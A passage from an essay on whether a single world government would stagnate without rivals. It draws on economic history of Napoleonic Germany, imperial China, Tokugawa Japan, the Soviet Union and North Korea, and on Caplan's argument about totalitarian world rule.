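| Gap in percentage points | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

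The gap widened after 1850. Acemoglu and Cantoni argue that this happened because free entry into trades mattered most once industrial techniques were spreading across the continent. In their main estimate, each year of French rule added 0.63 percentage points to the urban share by 1900, or 12 points for the Rhineland's 19 years.

Simply comparing reformed and unreformed states could mislead, because rulers who chose to reform may have had more promising economies to begin with. Acemoglu and Cantoni therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each territory's reform index from how long the French had ruled it, then compared urban growth with the predicted index, which leaves out reforms that rulers chose for their own reasons. Ten more years of reform were associated with a share of people living in towns about 3 percentage points higher.

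This method works only if French rule affected growth through the reforms alone. The results are also weaker when small territories count as much as large ones. Acemoglu and Cantoni acknowledged that the benefits were statistically significant only in some versions of the test. They were more confident that the reforms had done no lasting harm.

The table gives reason for caution. The gap was already wider in 1800 than in 1850, although by 1800 the French had controlled the Rhineland and the Palatinate for only about five years and had not yet taken over the other territories. Between 1850 and 1900, the urban share grew by a factor of 2.9 in both groups. The occupied territories gained more percentage points because they started from a higher level.

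### Dates, coal and a head start

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, first objected to the reform dates in the index. They dropped serfdom, because it had practically ended in much of western Germany before Napoleon arrived, and redated 31 of the 57 remaining entries. For example, Acemoglu and Cantoni dated the civil code in several states to 1900, when all of Germany adopted one, although those states had established equality before the law much earlier by other means. With the new dates, the index for 1850 averages 33 in the occupied territories, 29 in the unoccupied west and 32 in the east. If the new dates are right, French rule made little difference to how long Germans had lived under the reforms.

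Their second objection was that most of the occupations were too short to change how people behaved. They mistakenly calculated that only 5 percent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years; their own population figures give about 14 percent. Even so, most of the occupied population lived under French rule for only three to six years. Longer occupation also did not reliably bring more reform. With the original dates, territories that the French held for three or six years accumulated reforms more slowly than territories they never occupied. This undermines the first stage of the method, which is valid only if French rule pushed reform in the same direction everywhere.

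Kopsidis and Bromley thought coal was a better explanation. German industry grew up around deep coal seams that miners could reach only after 1830, with English technical help, and two of the three territories that became major producers happened to lie in the area of French rule. Acemoglu and Cantoni had tested for this by leaving out the Ruhr. The estimated benefit of French rule shrank only slightly but was no longer statistically significant, and the Rhineland, which also had coal, remained in the sample. The coal figures are inconclusive too, because they show that towns grew where mining grew, but not how much mining there would have been under the old laws.

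The regions that France occupied also had a head start. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, examined data on 447 Prussian counties. Around 1800, manufacturing employed 9.7 percent of the population in the west of Prussia and 3.6 percent in the east, and most of the French reforms were in the west. A mechanised spinning mill had opened in the Rhineland in 1784, ten years before the French took control. Once Edwards allowed for regional differences like these, he found no benefit from French rule. His figures also cast doubt on using the urban share of the population to measure prosperity. That share was about the same in both halves of Prussia, because much western industry was in villages, out of reach of the guilds.

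Patents are more relevant to stagnation. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* reports that counties with the longest French occupation had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. The civil code and the abolition of guilds had the strongest effects. The patents date from around 1900, and according to the authors' VoxEU summary, differences in local economic development did not drive the result. That partly answers Edwards's objection. But the counties with the longest occupation were all on the western edge of Germany, where industry and trade were already strong, so the effect of French law is still hard to separate from that of being in the Rhineland.

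### Reform without a conqueror

Foreign armies imposed all these reforms, and a single global order would never face a foreign army. In an earlier version of the Napoleonic study, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) suggested that imposed reforms work when they are radical enough to weaken local elites permanently, and gave postwar Germany and Japan as further examples. If only an outsider could do this, a global order would have no way to remove entrenched interests. But these cases cannot show how often countries reform themselves, because economists picked them for being conquests. A conquered country did not choose its reforms, which makes their effects easier to isolate.

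German history includes several examples of reform from within. Baden abolished serfdom in 1783 and the Archbishop of Mainz removed its last remnants in his lands in 1787, both before the French Revolution. Prussia legally abolished serfdom in 1807 and opened its trades to everyone in 1810, going further than the French did in some of the states they controlled. Prussian officials had debated these changes for decades, and Edwards writes that they acted because Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806. Kopsidis and Bromley put more weight on the officials' own plans for developing the countryside. If Edwards is right, Prussia is another case of a rival forcing change, and a global order with no rivals could have capable reformers whose plans are never carried out.

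Conquerors can also protect the old order. By about 1810 Napoleon mainly wanted troops from his German allies, and he needed the support of their nobles, so he let the nobles redefine their feudal rights as private property. In much of southwestern Germany those rights lasted until peasant uprisings and the revolution of 1848 ended them. A world government that relied on local elites to keep order might make the same bargain, and if it could suppress every uprising, the bargain could last much longer.

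Even in occupied Germany, some of the reform came from Germans. The day after the Americans' new currency was introduced, Erhard abolished most price controls and rationing on his own authority. He had been planning a postwar market economy since 1943, when such planning was illegal, and the country's leading industrial lobby had paid for the work.

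## Unified empires and Tokugawa Japan

West Germany and Japan rebuilt in a world of rival states. Some earlier societies went for generations without a serious rival, though they differed in how much they traded and how much they competed internally.

| Society | Rivals | Openness to foreign goods and ideas | Internal competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1500–1800 | Many states of similar strength | High | Strong |
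| Northern Song China, 960–1127 | Powerful neighbours to the north | High, with a busy sea trade | Active private markets under one bureaucracy |
| Ming China, 1368–1644 | Mongols, later Manchus | Private overseas trade illegal until 1567 | Private markets under one bureaucracy |
| Qing China, 1760–1839 | None that could threaten it | European traders allowed only at Canton | Private markets under one bureaucracy |
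| Tokugawa Japan, 1603–1868 | Almost none until the 1850s | Limited trade, mostly through Nagasaki | More than 200 self-governing domains |

If political unity stops invention, invention should have stopped in all four Asian cases. If the cause is instead a lack of rivals, invention should have slowed under the Qing and the Tokugawa but not under the Song.

### Europe's failure to reunite

The Roman Empire ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's lasting political division after Rome was the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution. Other historians credit Europe's growth to parliaments, independent cities, overseas colonies or a community of scholars who could move between countries. Scheidel thinks a restored empire would have prevented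 all of these.

One of Scheidel's examples is the fleet the Ming court sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. The voyages served the dynasty's prestige, and they ended when opinion at court changed. China had no second government that could have continued them, whereas Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after failing to persuade the king of Portugal. But according to *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, by the economic historian Mark Koyama (2021), Scheidel also describes the Ming voyages as enormously expensive and without material benefit. Ending them may have been sensible, but nobody could find out because only one government made the decision.

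Attacks from the northern steppe partly explain China's unity. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, report that steppe horsemen attacked China about 2.5 times per decade. Small states lacked the resources to defend that frontier, so the threat favoured one large state. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a long-run probability of unification 6 to 8 percentage points higher. Europe's enemies came from several directions, which made one central defence less useful. China was therefore never without rivals for long, although it rarely faced a state of its own size and kind.

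Ko and colleagues found that unity had benefits. In 1750 the Chinese government collected taxes worth 11.8 grams of silver per person, while European states averaged 58 grams. China could spend less because its provinces did not have to arm against one another. Its population also grew faster than Europe's in peacetime.

But when the empire broke down, it could break down everywhere at once. Five wars in China before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. The Mongol conquest of the thirteenth century coincided with the loss of about a third of China's population. Ko and colleagues conjecture that such disasters set back invention because much technical knowledge existed only in craftsmen's heads and died with them. A modern global order would probably lose less knowledge in a collapse, since most of it would be kept in writing and on computers, but there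 would be no region outside the order to escape the collapse.

The comparison between China and Europe is a weak test of either theory because the Industrial Revolution began only once and the two regions differed in far more than their number of governments. Koyama largely agrees with Scheidel but concedes that nobody can yet quantify how much Europe's division mattered. He also notes that scholars have studied India and the Middle East much less closely.

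### Inventions under one government

Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared periods within China instead. This is a better test because the language, the geography and much of the culture stayed the same. He scored each dynasty's inventiveness using a collection of 10,350 inventions, according to Jesus College, Cambridge. The score peaks in the centuries of division between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the rise of the Sui in 581. Huang blames the later decline on the order the Sui imposed, especially the imperial examinations, The Japan Times (2024) reports. Men seeking government posts spent years memorising classical texts for these examinations.

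When Huang presented this work, his audience questioned the score. It gives all inventions equal weight, so gunpowder counts the same as an improved hoe. It also depends on population figures, which are especially unreliable for the period that scores highest. Official records imply that China's population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han collapsed. Ko and colleagues prefer an estimate of 23 million for the late third century, because a government in chaos loses track of people who are still alive. Using the official figure instead would more than triple the calculated number of inventions per person.

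The Northern Song dynasty also fits Huang's explanation poorly. It governed most of China and greatly expanded the examinations, yet its subjects were very inventive. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) lists some of their achievements. Ironworkers commonly smelted with coke in the eleventh century, long before the British did. Farmers used seed drills and planted quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. Potters exported porcelain in large quantities.

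Unity did not prevent invention under the Song, but the dynasty had dangerous neighbours, paid some of them to keep the peace, and lost northern China to invaders in 1127. The Song is good evidence against blaming stagnation on unity alone, and is compatible with the view that rivals encourage invention. Its extensive sea trade may have mattered as much to invention as its enemies did.

### Chinese incomes

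*China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018) estimated China's income per person back to 980. It found no trend under the Northern Song or the Ming. Under the Qing, income per person fell by 0.34 percent a year, and by 1840 it was about 70 percent of its level in 980. In 2021, after criticism from the economic historian Peter Solar, Broadberry and colleagues reduced their Ming figures by an average of 14 percent, but their estimate of the Qing decline hardly changed. The richest region, the Yangzi Delta, kept up with the leading parts of Europe until about 1700.

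China's decline began around 1700, half a century before the Qing destroyed their last strong enemy on the steppe, the Dzungar Mongols. This weakens the theory that China declined because it lacked rivals, which the timing otherwise seems to support. Between the 1690s and the 1840s, China's population also nearly tripled while its output grew by about 80 percent, so each farmer had less land.

Broadberry and Zhai tried to separate these causes with growth accounting, the method that Eichengreen and Ritschl applied to West Germany. They gave skills, capital and land a weight of 0.2 each:

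*productivity growth = growth of income per person − 0.2 × (growth of skills + growth of capital + growth of land)*

with all three inputs measured per person. To track skills, they counted book titles. Their counts begin only in 1131, and for the Northern Song they entered no growth in skills at all. Since the population was growing, skill per person then seems to fall, and the formula turns that into a rise in productivity. Under the Ming, the number of titles grew quickly, which has the opposite effect. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives if skill per person never changed.

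| Yearly growth in China | Income per person | Productivity, as published | Productivity with constant skill per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Song, 980s–1120s | −0.09% | 0.13% | −0.04% |
| Ming, 1400s–1620s | 0.03% | −0.18% | 0.03% |
| Fall of the Ming and Qing conquest, 1620s–1690s | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Qing, 1690s–1840s | −0.30% | −0.10% | −0.15% |

The Song gain and the Ming loss both depend on the book counts, so the list of Song inventions is better evidence than the Song productivity figure. The Qing decline and the rise during the fall of the Ming appear with or without the book counts. But that rise is weak evidence that political division helps, because China lost about a quarter of its people in those wars and the survivors had more land.

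According to the published figures, lower productivity explains about a third of the fall in income under the Qing, and shrinking land per person explains nearly as much. Peace and low taxes had encouraged population growth, which left less land for each person. In a farming society, the lack of rivals could therefore make people poorer without affecting invention. An industrial world order would depend much less on farmland.

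Some historians reasonably see the eighteenth century as a success for China, because the Qing settled new territory and a huge commercial economy fed hundreds of millions of people. But Broadberry and Zhai cite research showing that China's regional grain markets became less connected during the period. A single government does not automatically create a single market, so a global order might not either.

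### Divided regions that stood still

Between 1300 and 1800, income per person had no upward trend in Italy, Spain, France, Germany, Sweden, Poland or Portugal, although all of them had plenty of rivals. Only Britain and the Netherlands achieved lasting growth. Rivals can copy a successful country's methods, but they can also try to ruin its trade. The Dutch lost ground after the middle of the seventeenth century, when British and French trade policies pushed them out of markets.

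According to a review of Scheidel's book in Reason, Southeast Asia was the only other densely populated part of Eurasia that stayed as divided as Europe. Southeast Asia did not industrialise on its own, and neither did India, which had many warring states in the eighteenth century. Rivalry between states is therefore not enough to produce modern growth. It might still be necessary, or it might have kept European incomes from falling as far as China's did.

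Europeans paid taxes to fund their wars, and many died in them. Europe compares better on the number of wars that killed more than five million people, but that count stops at 1750, long before the two world wars. Any assessment that credits Europe's rivalries with its inventions should also include these deaths.

### When rulers stop fighting

One would expect a lack of rivals to affect weapons most. The historian Tonio Andrade reports in *Ways of War* that China's armies stayed equal or superior to Western ones for much longer than scholars had believed. The older account was that the Chinese invented gunpowder but used it only for fireworks. Andrade told Emory University (2016) that to explain why China later fell behind, one should look at how much fighting there was rather than at Chinese culture.

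China had often been divided and at war before the Qing secured their rule in 1683. From about 1760 it fought few major wars, and it was badly out of practice when Britain attacked in 1839. Chinese armies began to innovate again after foreign attacks and civil wars returned. This sequence is more persuasive evidence that war drives military innovation than a comparison with Europe, because the fighting changed while much else about China stayed the same. European weapons were improving unusually fast at the time, and China would have fallen behind even at its earlier pace, so the sequence does not show that Chinese weapons declined. Andrade warned that a lack of warfare was not the only cause, according to *The Gunpowder Age*, The Worthy House's review of his book.

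The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explained the difference with a model of two rulers who compete for a prize worth *P*, such as a province. The rulers put *z₁* and *z₂* units of soldiers, ships and guns into the war, and ruler 1 wins with probability *z₁*/(*z₁* + *z₂*). A unit costs them *c₁* and *c₂* respectively, and the cost is higher for a ruler who has trouble raising taxes. Going to war at all costs each of them a further *b*. If each ruler chooses the best response to the other, then

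*total force = P / (c₁ + c₂)*

*ruler 2's expected gain = P × c₁² / (c₁ + c₂)² − b*

Rulers learn by fighting, so weapons improve faster when the total force is larger. Ruler 2 will not fight if the expected gain is negative. In all three cases in the table, the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and the stronger ruler pays 1 per unit of force.

| Weaker ruler's cost per unit | Weaker ruler's chance of winning | Weaker ruler's expected gain | Total force in the war |
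|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 33 |
| 4 | 20% | −6 | No war |

In the last case, the stronger ruler takes the prize unopposed and learns nothing. A ruler with no rivals would always be in this position, so the model predicts that military technology would stop improving.

Hoffman's model also predicts that a weak rival makes no difference, because the rival does not fight. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, even a small danger of conquest can persuade a ruler to innovate. The models differ because Hoffman's rulers learn from actual wars, while Acemoglu and Robinson's can act on the fear of one. Qing China, whose neighbours were mostly weak, looks more like Hoffman's case of a weak rival, while Sweden, which built railways in the 1850s because of a war it never joined, looks more like Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

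According to Daudin's (2016) review, Hoffman's theory also requires rulers to use gunpowder and be able to copy one another's improvements. China, Russia and the Ottoman Empire had less reason to develop guns because they also had to fight nomads, against whom early guns were of little use. India had frequent wars, but its rulers struggled to raise money for them. Only Europe met every condition for centuries, so the theory fits the history well, but few cases remain that could contradict it.

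A world at peace has little need for better weapons, but stagnation in military technology might also slow civilian technology. John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon, for example, also made accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Hoffman counts even the Industrial Revolution among the consequences of Europe's lead in gunpowder technology, along with colonialism and the slave trade. A global order could pay for research directly, without wars, but its rulers would need a reason other than war to spend the money.

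### Japan under the Tokugawa

Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and generals had reorganised their armies around them. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600, and after a rebellion in 1637–38 Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. Gunsmiths lost most of their business, and gun designs changed very little.

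Tokugawa Japan mainly stopped improving its guns. Lords still kept muskets in their armouries and farmers used them to scare animals off their crops, contrary to the popular story that Japan gave up guns altogether. Daudin, summarising Hoffman, describes the country as "unlucky in enjoying peace". Peace is unlucky in this sense only for a country that will one day have to fight, a prospect Japan faced when American warships arrived in 1853.

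Japan's economy advanced more than its firearms did. Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues found in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730–1874* (2019) that Japan's income per person rose before 1868, while incomes in China and India fell. An earlier version by Broadberry, Bassino and colleagues estimates that Japan's income per person grew only 0.08 percent a year from 730, which multiplies it by about 2.5 over eleven centuries. Most of the increase came between 1450 and 1600 and after 1721.

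The first of these periods supports the case for rivalry, since it was mostly one of civil war and Japan was open to European trade in its last decades. But income also grew after 1721, when the country was unified, peaceful and largely closed. Between the two periods, income per person was stable, but the population rose from about 17 million in 1600 to roughly 30 million, so the economy as a whole grew substantially. The dates are approximate because estimates exist for only a few years before 1868. The year 1721 appears as a turning point partly because the government carried out its first national population survey then.

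Competition among the domains may have helped growth. Each lord had his own budget and needed cash, partly because the shogun, the military ruler, required lords to spend much of their time in the capital, Edo. Many lords encouraged products they could sell in Osaka and Edo, such as indigo from Awa. But some set up monopolies and blocked one another's goods, much as medieval towns did. It is unclear how much this rivalry added to growth on balance. But Japan does show that a society without foreign rivals can keep some competition among its parts for a very long time.

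### Closure or a lack of rivals?

Japan's income per person was still less than half of Britain's in the 1850s. Some of that gap came from closing the country to trade, which a global order would have no reason to imitate. Foreign powers forced Japan to open its ports in 1859, and Bernhofen and Brown used this as a natural experiment because the country had been almost self-sufficient, it did not choose when to open, and records of its prices from before and after survive.

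*An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) calculates an upper limit on how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with free trade. The paper values Japan's imports and exports at prices from before it opened to trade. If Japan sells silk worth 100 at those prices and buys cloth worth 180, the gain is at most 80. It could be less, because Japanese producers have shifted towards silk, and their new mix of goods is worth no more than the old one at the old prices. For the whole economy, the upper limit was about 8 to 9 percent of Japan's income.

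So exchanging goods would have closed only a small part of the gap with Britain. But the estimate covers only the gains from specialisation. It leaves out access to foreign books, engineers and machines such as the steam engine, and that access probably mattered far more in the long run.

The harm from lacking rivals is harder to isolate, because trade, foreign knowledge and foreign danger all reached Japan within a few years. The best evidence concerns techniques that the Japanese already had. In 1635 the shogun's government banned lords from building large ships, which could have carried troops against it, although Japanese shipwrights knew how to build them. The government lifted the ban in 1853, within months of seeing the American fleet. Its fear of its own lords had outweighed the usefulness of the ships for more than two centuries, until a foreign threat changed that. This is one law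 about a military technology, so it is weak evidence of how many civilian inventions went unused.

The domains' independence also mattered in the crisis. In 1850, Saga, a domain near Nagasaki, used a Dutch book to begin building a furnace for casting iron cannon. Satsuma and Chōshū bought foreign weapons, overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and helped found a government that adopted Western industry. Regions that govern themselves can therefore preserve the ability to replace a failing centre. In a global order, they would have to replace it without foreign weapons, and against a government that might be far better able to watch them.

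## Closed communist economies

The Soviet Union closed its borders while competing with the richest and best-armed countries in the world, whereas Tokugawa Japan did so when few foreigners threatened it. The Soviet government restricted trade, kept most citizens from travelling abroad and censored foreign books and broadcasts. The country stagnated despite this competition, so it is awkward evidence for the theory that states stagnate for lack of rivals. It is better evidence about the effects of closure and central control, both of which a global order could avoid.

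Closure did not prevent fast growth at first. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2001) judged the Soviet Union arguably the second most successful economy in the world between 1928 and 1970, after Japan. Growth then slowed. The total factor productivity (TFP) figures in the table account for land as well as labour and capital.

| Average yearly growth | Output | Labour | Capital | TFP |
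|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.3% | −0.5% |

Soviet statistics are unreliable, partly because planners judged managers by the output figures the managers themselves reported. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) compares three sets of estimates. For the early 1980s, annual growth was 3.5 percent in the official figures, below 2 percent in the CIA's estimates, and below 1 percent in those of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official numbers. All three show a large fall in growth since the 1960s. By Harrison's preferred figures, Soviet output per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1929 to a little over a third in 1973, and then stopped catching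 up.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and human capital (the skills and education of the workforce). According to the blog Nintil, output per person grew by 2.36 percent a year, slightly faster than in the West, but their equation predicted 4.7 percent. Over 29 years, output per person would about double at the first rate and nearly quadruple at the second. Many countries grew more slowly than the Soviet Union, so the ranking reflects how little growth the Soviets got for their investment.

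### Machines without workers

One explanation for the Soviet Union's economic slowdown is that the country ran out of people to operate its new machines. In 1928 it had millions of underemployed peasants, and each new factory could put some of them to work. By the 1970s nearly everyone had a job. The share of main-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1985.

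Extra machines can still raise output if they replace workers easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman estimated it for the Soviet Union with the formula

*output = A · [h · K⁻ᵖ + (1 − h) · L⁻ᵖ]^(−1/p)*

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is overall efficiency and *h* is the weight of capital. He found an *h* of 0.639 and a *p* of 1.481. The elasticity is 1/(1 + *p*), or about 0.4, while estimates for Japan and other rich countries are 1 or more. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and the workforce never grows. Doubling the capital then raises output by 43 percent, doubling it again adds 21 percent, and a third doubling adds 9 percent. With an elasticity of 1 and the same *h*, every doubling would add 56 percent.

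Allen combined this formula with actual Soviet investment rates and reproduced the country's 1989 output per person to within 10 percent. Easterly and Fischer also blamed a low elasticity. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in their statistics that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but reached the same conclusion with a modified model.

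The formula does not explain why Soviet machines seemed such poor substitutes for workers. Allen concluded that the low elasticity was an illusion, and that the Soviets had wasted their investment on modernising old plants and on costly projects in Siberia. Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union in 1950 and invested a similar share of its income over the next four decades, yet by 1989 its output per person was two and a half times as high. In the Soviet iron and steel industry, capital grew by 55 percent between 1975 and 1985, while employment rose by 9 percent and output by only 10 percent. *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (Kukić, 2024) separates the efficiency of labour from that of capital and reaches a compatible result. Soviet workers were catching up with American workers in efficiency for most of the postwar period, but the efficiency of capital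 fell, mainly because of buildings, many of which Kukić suspects stood unfinished.

### Who kept paying

The Soviet state rescued its enterprises however much they lost, while a private firm that wasted as much would have gone bankrupt. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this arrangement the soft budget constraint. Because their enterprises could not go bankrupt, managers had little reason to economise and a strong incentive to ask for more workers and machines.

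Soft budgets were not always harmful, though. In Allen's simulation of the 1930s, they raised the capital stock of 1939 by 23 percent, because they paid enterprises to hire people who would otherwise have been unemployed. By the 1970s, labour was scarce, and factories that kept workers they did not need left other factories short. This could help explain a puzzle raised by Easterly and Fischer, which is how Soviet institutions could have caused a sudden slowdown when they hardly changed around 1970. The same institutions could have started to do damage once labour was scarce.

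Olson attributed the Soviet slowdown to collusion. The manager of a tractor plant and the ministry official above them both benefit from understating what the plant can produce, because it gets them an easier target. Such collusion takes time to develop, since people must learn whom they can trust. Stalin's purges kept breaking up these partnerships, while Brezhnev left officials in their posts for decades. On this account, a dictatorship that bans every lobby can still stagnate, and so could a global one. The gradual fall in output growth fits this explanation, but the productivity figures fit it less well, because they hold steady until 1970 and then drop. Nobody has measured the collusion, which the participants had good reason to hide.

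Even without collusion, managers had a reason to avoid new products. Changing a production line slowed output for a while, and their bonuses depended on each month's output. Leonid Brezhnev complained that enterprises avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense". Makers of oil-drilling equipment, for example, assigned their research staff to produce rigs. But Soviet cement plants experimented constantly and adopted improved kilns, so the incentives cannot have been as uniformly bad as Brezhnev implied.

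### Weapons and gas pipelines

The Soviet Union's technology was best in weapons and space, where it competed most directly with the United States. The same government ran civilian industry behind the same borders, with much worse results. Even the gas industry, a top civilian priority in the 1970s and 1980s, had to import nearly all of the 21,000 kilometres of wide steel pipe it needed for new pipelines. The main compressor factory never built a reliable 25-megawatt model, and the most successful large Soviet compressor used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

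This contrast fits the theory that rivals keep a country inventive. But the military also got the best engineers and materials, so it is impossible to say how much of its success came from those and how much came from competing with the Americans.

The arms race may also have made civilian technology worse. By CIA estimates, defence spending rose from 12 percent of output in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s, and the defence ministries took most of the new research staff. Fewer inventions came into use each year, and the decline was largely in civilian industry. If the arms race caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it explains 2 of the 3.2 percentage points by which Soviet growth fell between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Easterly and Fischer found a smaller effect, and in a passage that Nintil quotes, they argue that civilian research grew substantially between 1959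 and 1984. If Allen is right, rivalry improved Soviet missiles at the expense of civilian technology, and a global order would avoid that loss.

### Catching up and leading

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more generally, in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), that centralised systems are good at catch-up growth and bad at inventing. A country that is catching up already knows what to build, so its planners can copy a foreign steelworks, set targets and punish delays. At the technological frontier nobody knows which design will work, so progress depends on many people trying different things. Frey draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners lack the local knowledge this requires. The Soviet Union put its microelectronics research in Zelenograd, a centrally run city near Moscow, whereas hundreds of firms in Silicon Valley could try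 their own ideas.

Frey applies the argument to Japan and to Western Europe after its postwar boom. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. This focus became less useful once the most important inventions began to come from software. He thinks the United States did better because its antitrust authorities had forced IBM and AT&T to make room for new companies. He worries that China is now recentralising, and that a few American firms are gaining too much control over AI.

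The Soviet case fits Frey's argument less well than Japan's does. Soviet output per person stopped catching up at little more than a third of the American level, when planners still had a vast amount left to copy. Either they were worse at copying than Frey suggests, or closed borders kept them from copying the things that mattered by then, such as computers. Yet the centralised Soviet system did reach the frontier in rocketry, perhaps because the goal was easy to state and the leadership would spend almost anything on it. "Centralised" is also a broad label here, since Japan's carmakers were private companies that competed fiercely with one another.

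A single global order would have no richer society to copy, but people might not notice a problem for decades, because its poor regions could still catch up with its rich ones. If regions that produce 40 percent of world output grew by 5 percent a year while the leading regions did not grow, world output would grow by 2 percent.

### North Korea

North Korea has kept out foreign travel, trade and news more completely than the Soviet Union did, and for longer. It is also the case economists know least about. The government has published almost no economic statistics since the 1960s, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates by South Korea's central bank. Estimates of deaths in the 1990s famine range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million. With that much uncertainty about deaths, growth rates reported to a decimal place deserve little trust.

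South Korea started with the same language and culture as North Korea and is now clearly many times richer. But North Korea has always had rivals, with South Korean and American troops just across the border. Like the Soviet Union, it built advanced weapons while its civilians stayed poor. It also had foreign patrons, first the Soviet Union and then China, and the famine came after Soviet aid ended. A closed global order would have no outside patron to rescue it and no richer neighbor to make its failure obvious.

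### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that last difference is the most dangerous one. He explained why in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). By totalitarian regimes he means those that tried to remake human nature through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. His argument has five steps:

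1. Misery does not bring these regimes down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.
2. They ended either through military defeat, as in Nazi Germany, or because a new leader gave up totalitarian methods, as in the Soviet Union and China.
3. New leaders gave them up mainly because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves.
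4. A regime could protect its future leaders from this knowledge by cutting off all contact, but it would then stop learning from abroad and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk.
5. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to envy. It could stagnate safely, and stagnation might even make it more stable.

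The fifth step depends on the absence of free countries. Caplan thought that a few totalitarian states dividing the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century. They would have rivals and fight wars, but their officials would see only other miserable countries.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall. He called these figures guesswork, but they imply that he gave a single world state at most a one in five chance, since a quarter of that chance cannot exceed 5 percent. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not. Combining his view with Caplan's 25 percent would put the danger above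 12 percent.

### Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev

The first two steps are fairly well supported. Harrison, for example, concluded that the Soviet economy had serious problems when Brezhnev died but was not yet hopeless. The third step is more doubtful, and the examples of leaders who changed course support it unevenly.

Nikita Khrushchev fits this explanation worst. He released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin, but he had not lost faith in communism. PONARS Eurasia's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014) recounts that in 1959, when Vice President Richard Nixon suggested that the Soviets led in rockets and the Americans in colour television, Khrushchev insisted that his country would win in television too. He had a simpler motive for ending the terror, since it had killed many of his colleagues and could have killed him.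 The blog Abandoned Footnotes describes a common pattern in which radical founders give way to careerists, who want to enjoy their privileges and avoid a revolution. Its examples include Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Erich Honecker of East Germany.

Deng is a better case for Caplan. He visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, weeks before the party adopted his reforms, and he had lived in France as a young man. But he also had plenty of evidence at home, where Mao's Great Leap Forward had starved about 30 million people and Mao had purged Deng twice. Leaders of a global order could learn from disasters like these without seeing a foreign country. Foreign examples also didn't persuade Deng to give up power. In 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and the party stayed in power.

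Mikhail Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he took office in 1985, and his generation had watched the Soviet Union stop catching up with the West. According to PONARS Eurasia, Soviet elites had tolerated a lower standard of living as long as the gap was shrinking, and lost faith when it stopped shrinking. But the older men who led the country in the 1970s could see the same economic figures, and they did little in response.

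Several communist regimes survived comparison with capitalist countries. East Germans watched West German television for decades, and their government fell only after Gorbachev stopped supporting it. Cuba's Communist Party outlasted the Soviet Union by decades, although many Cubans had relatives in Florida. Kim Jong Un, by most accounts, went to school in Switzerland and still took over his father's dictatorship. Albania, by contrast, isolated itself, but its communist government fell soon after those in the rest of Eastern Europe. These cases are not independent, and Caplan counted the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

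Officials under a world government would still want to be safe from their own secret police, as Khrushchev did. That motive could turn a murderous regime into a milder one, as long as leaders still died and others took their place. But Khrushchev and Deng both kept the one-party state. Only Gorbachev allowed changes that ended it, and the example of freer countries probably mattered most in his case.

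## Whether rivals and refuges changed values

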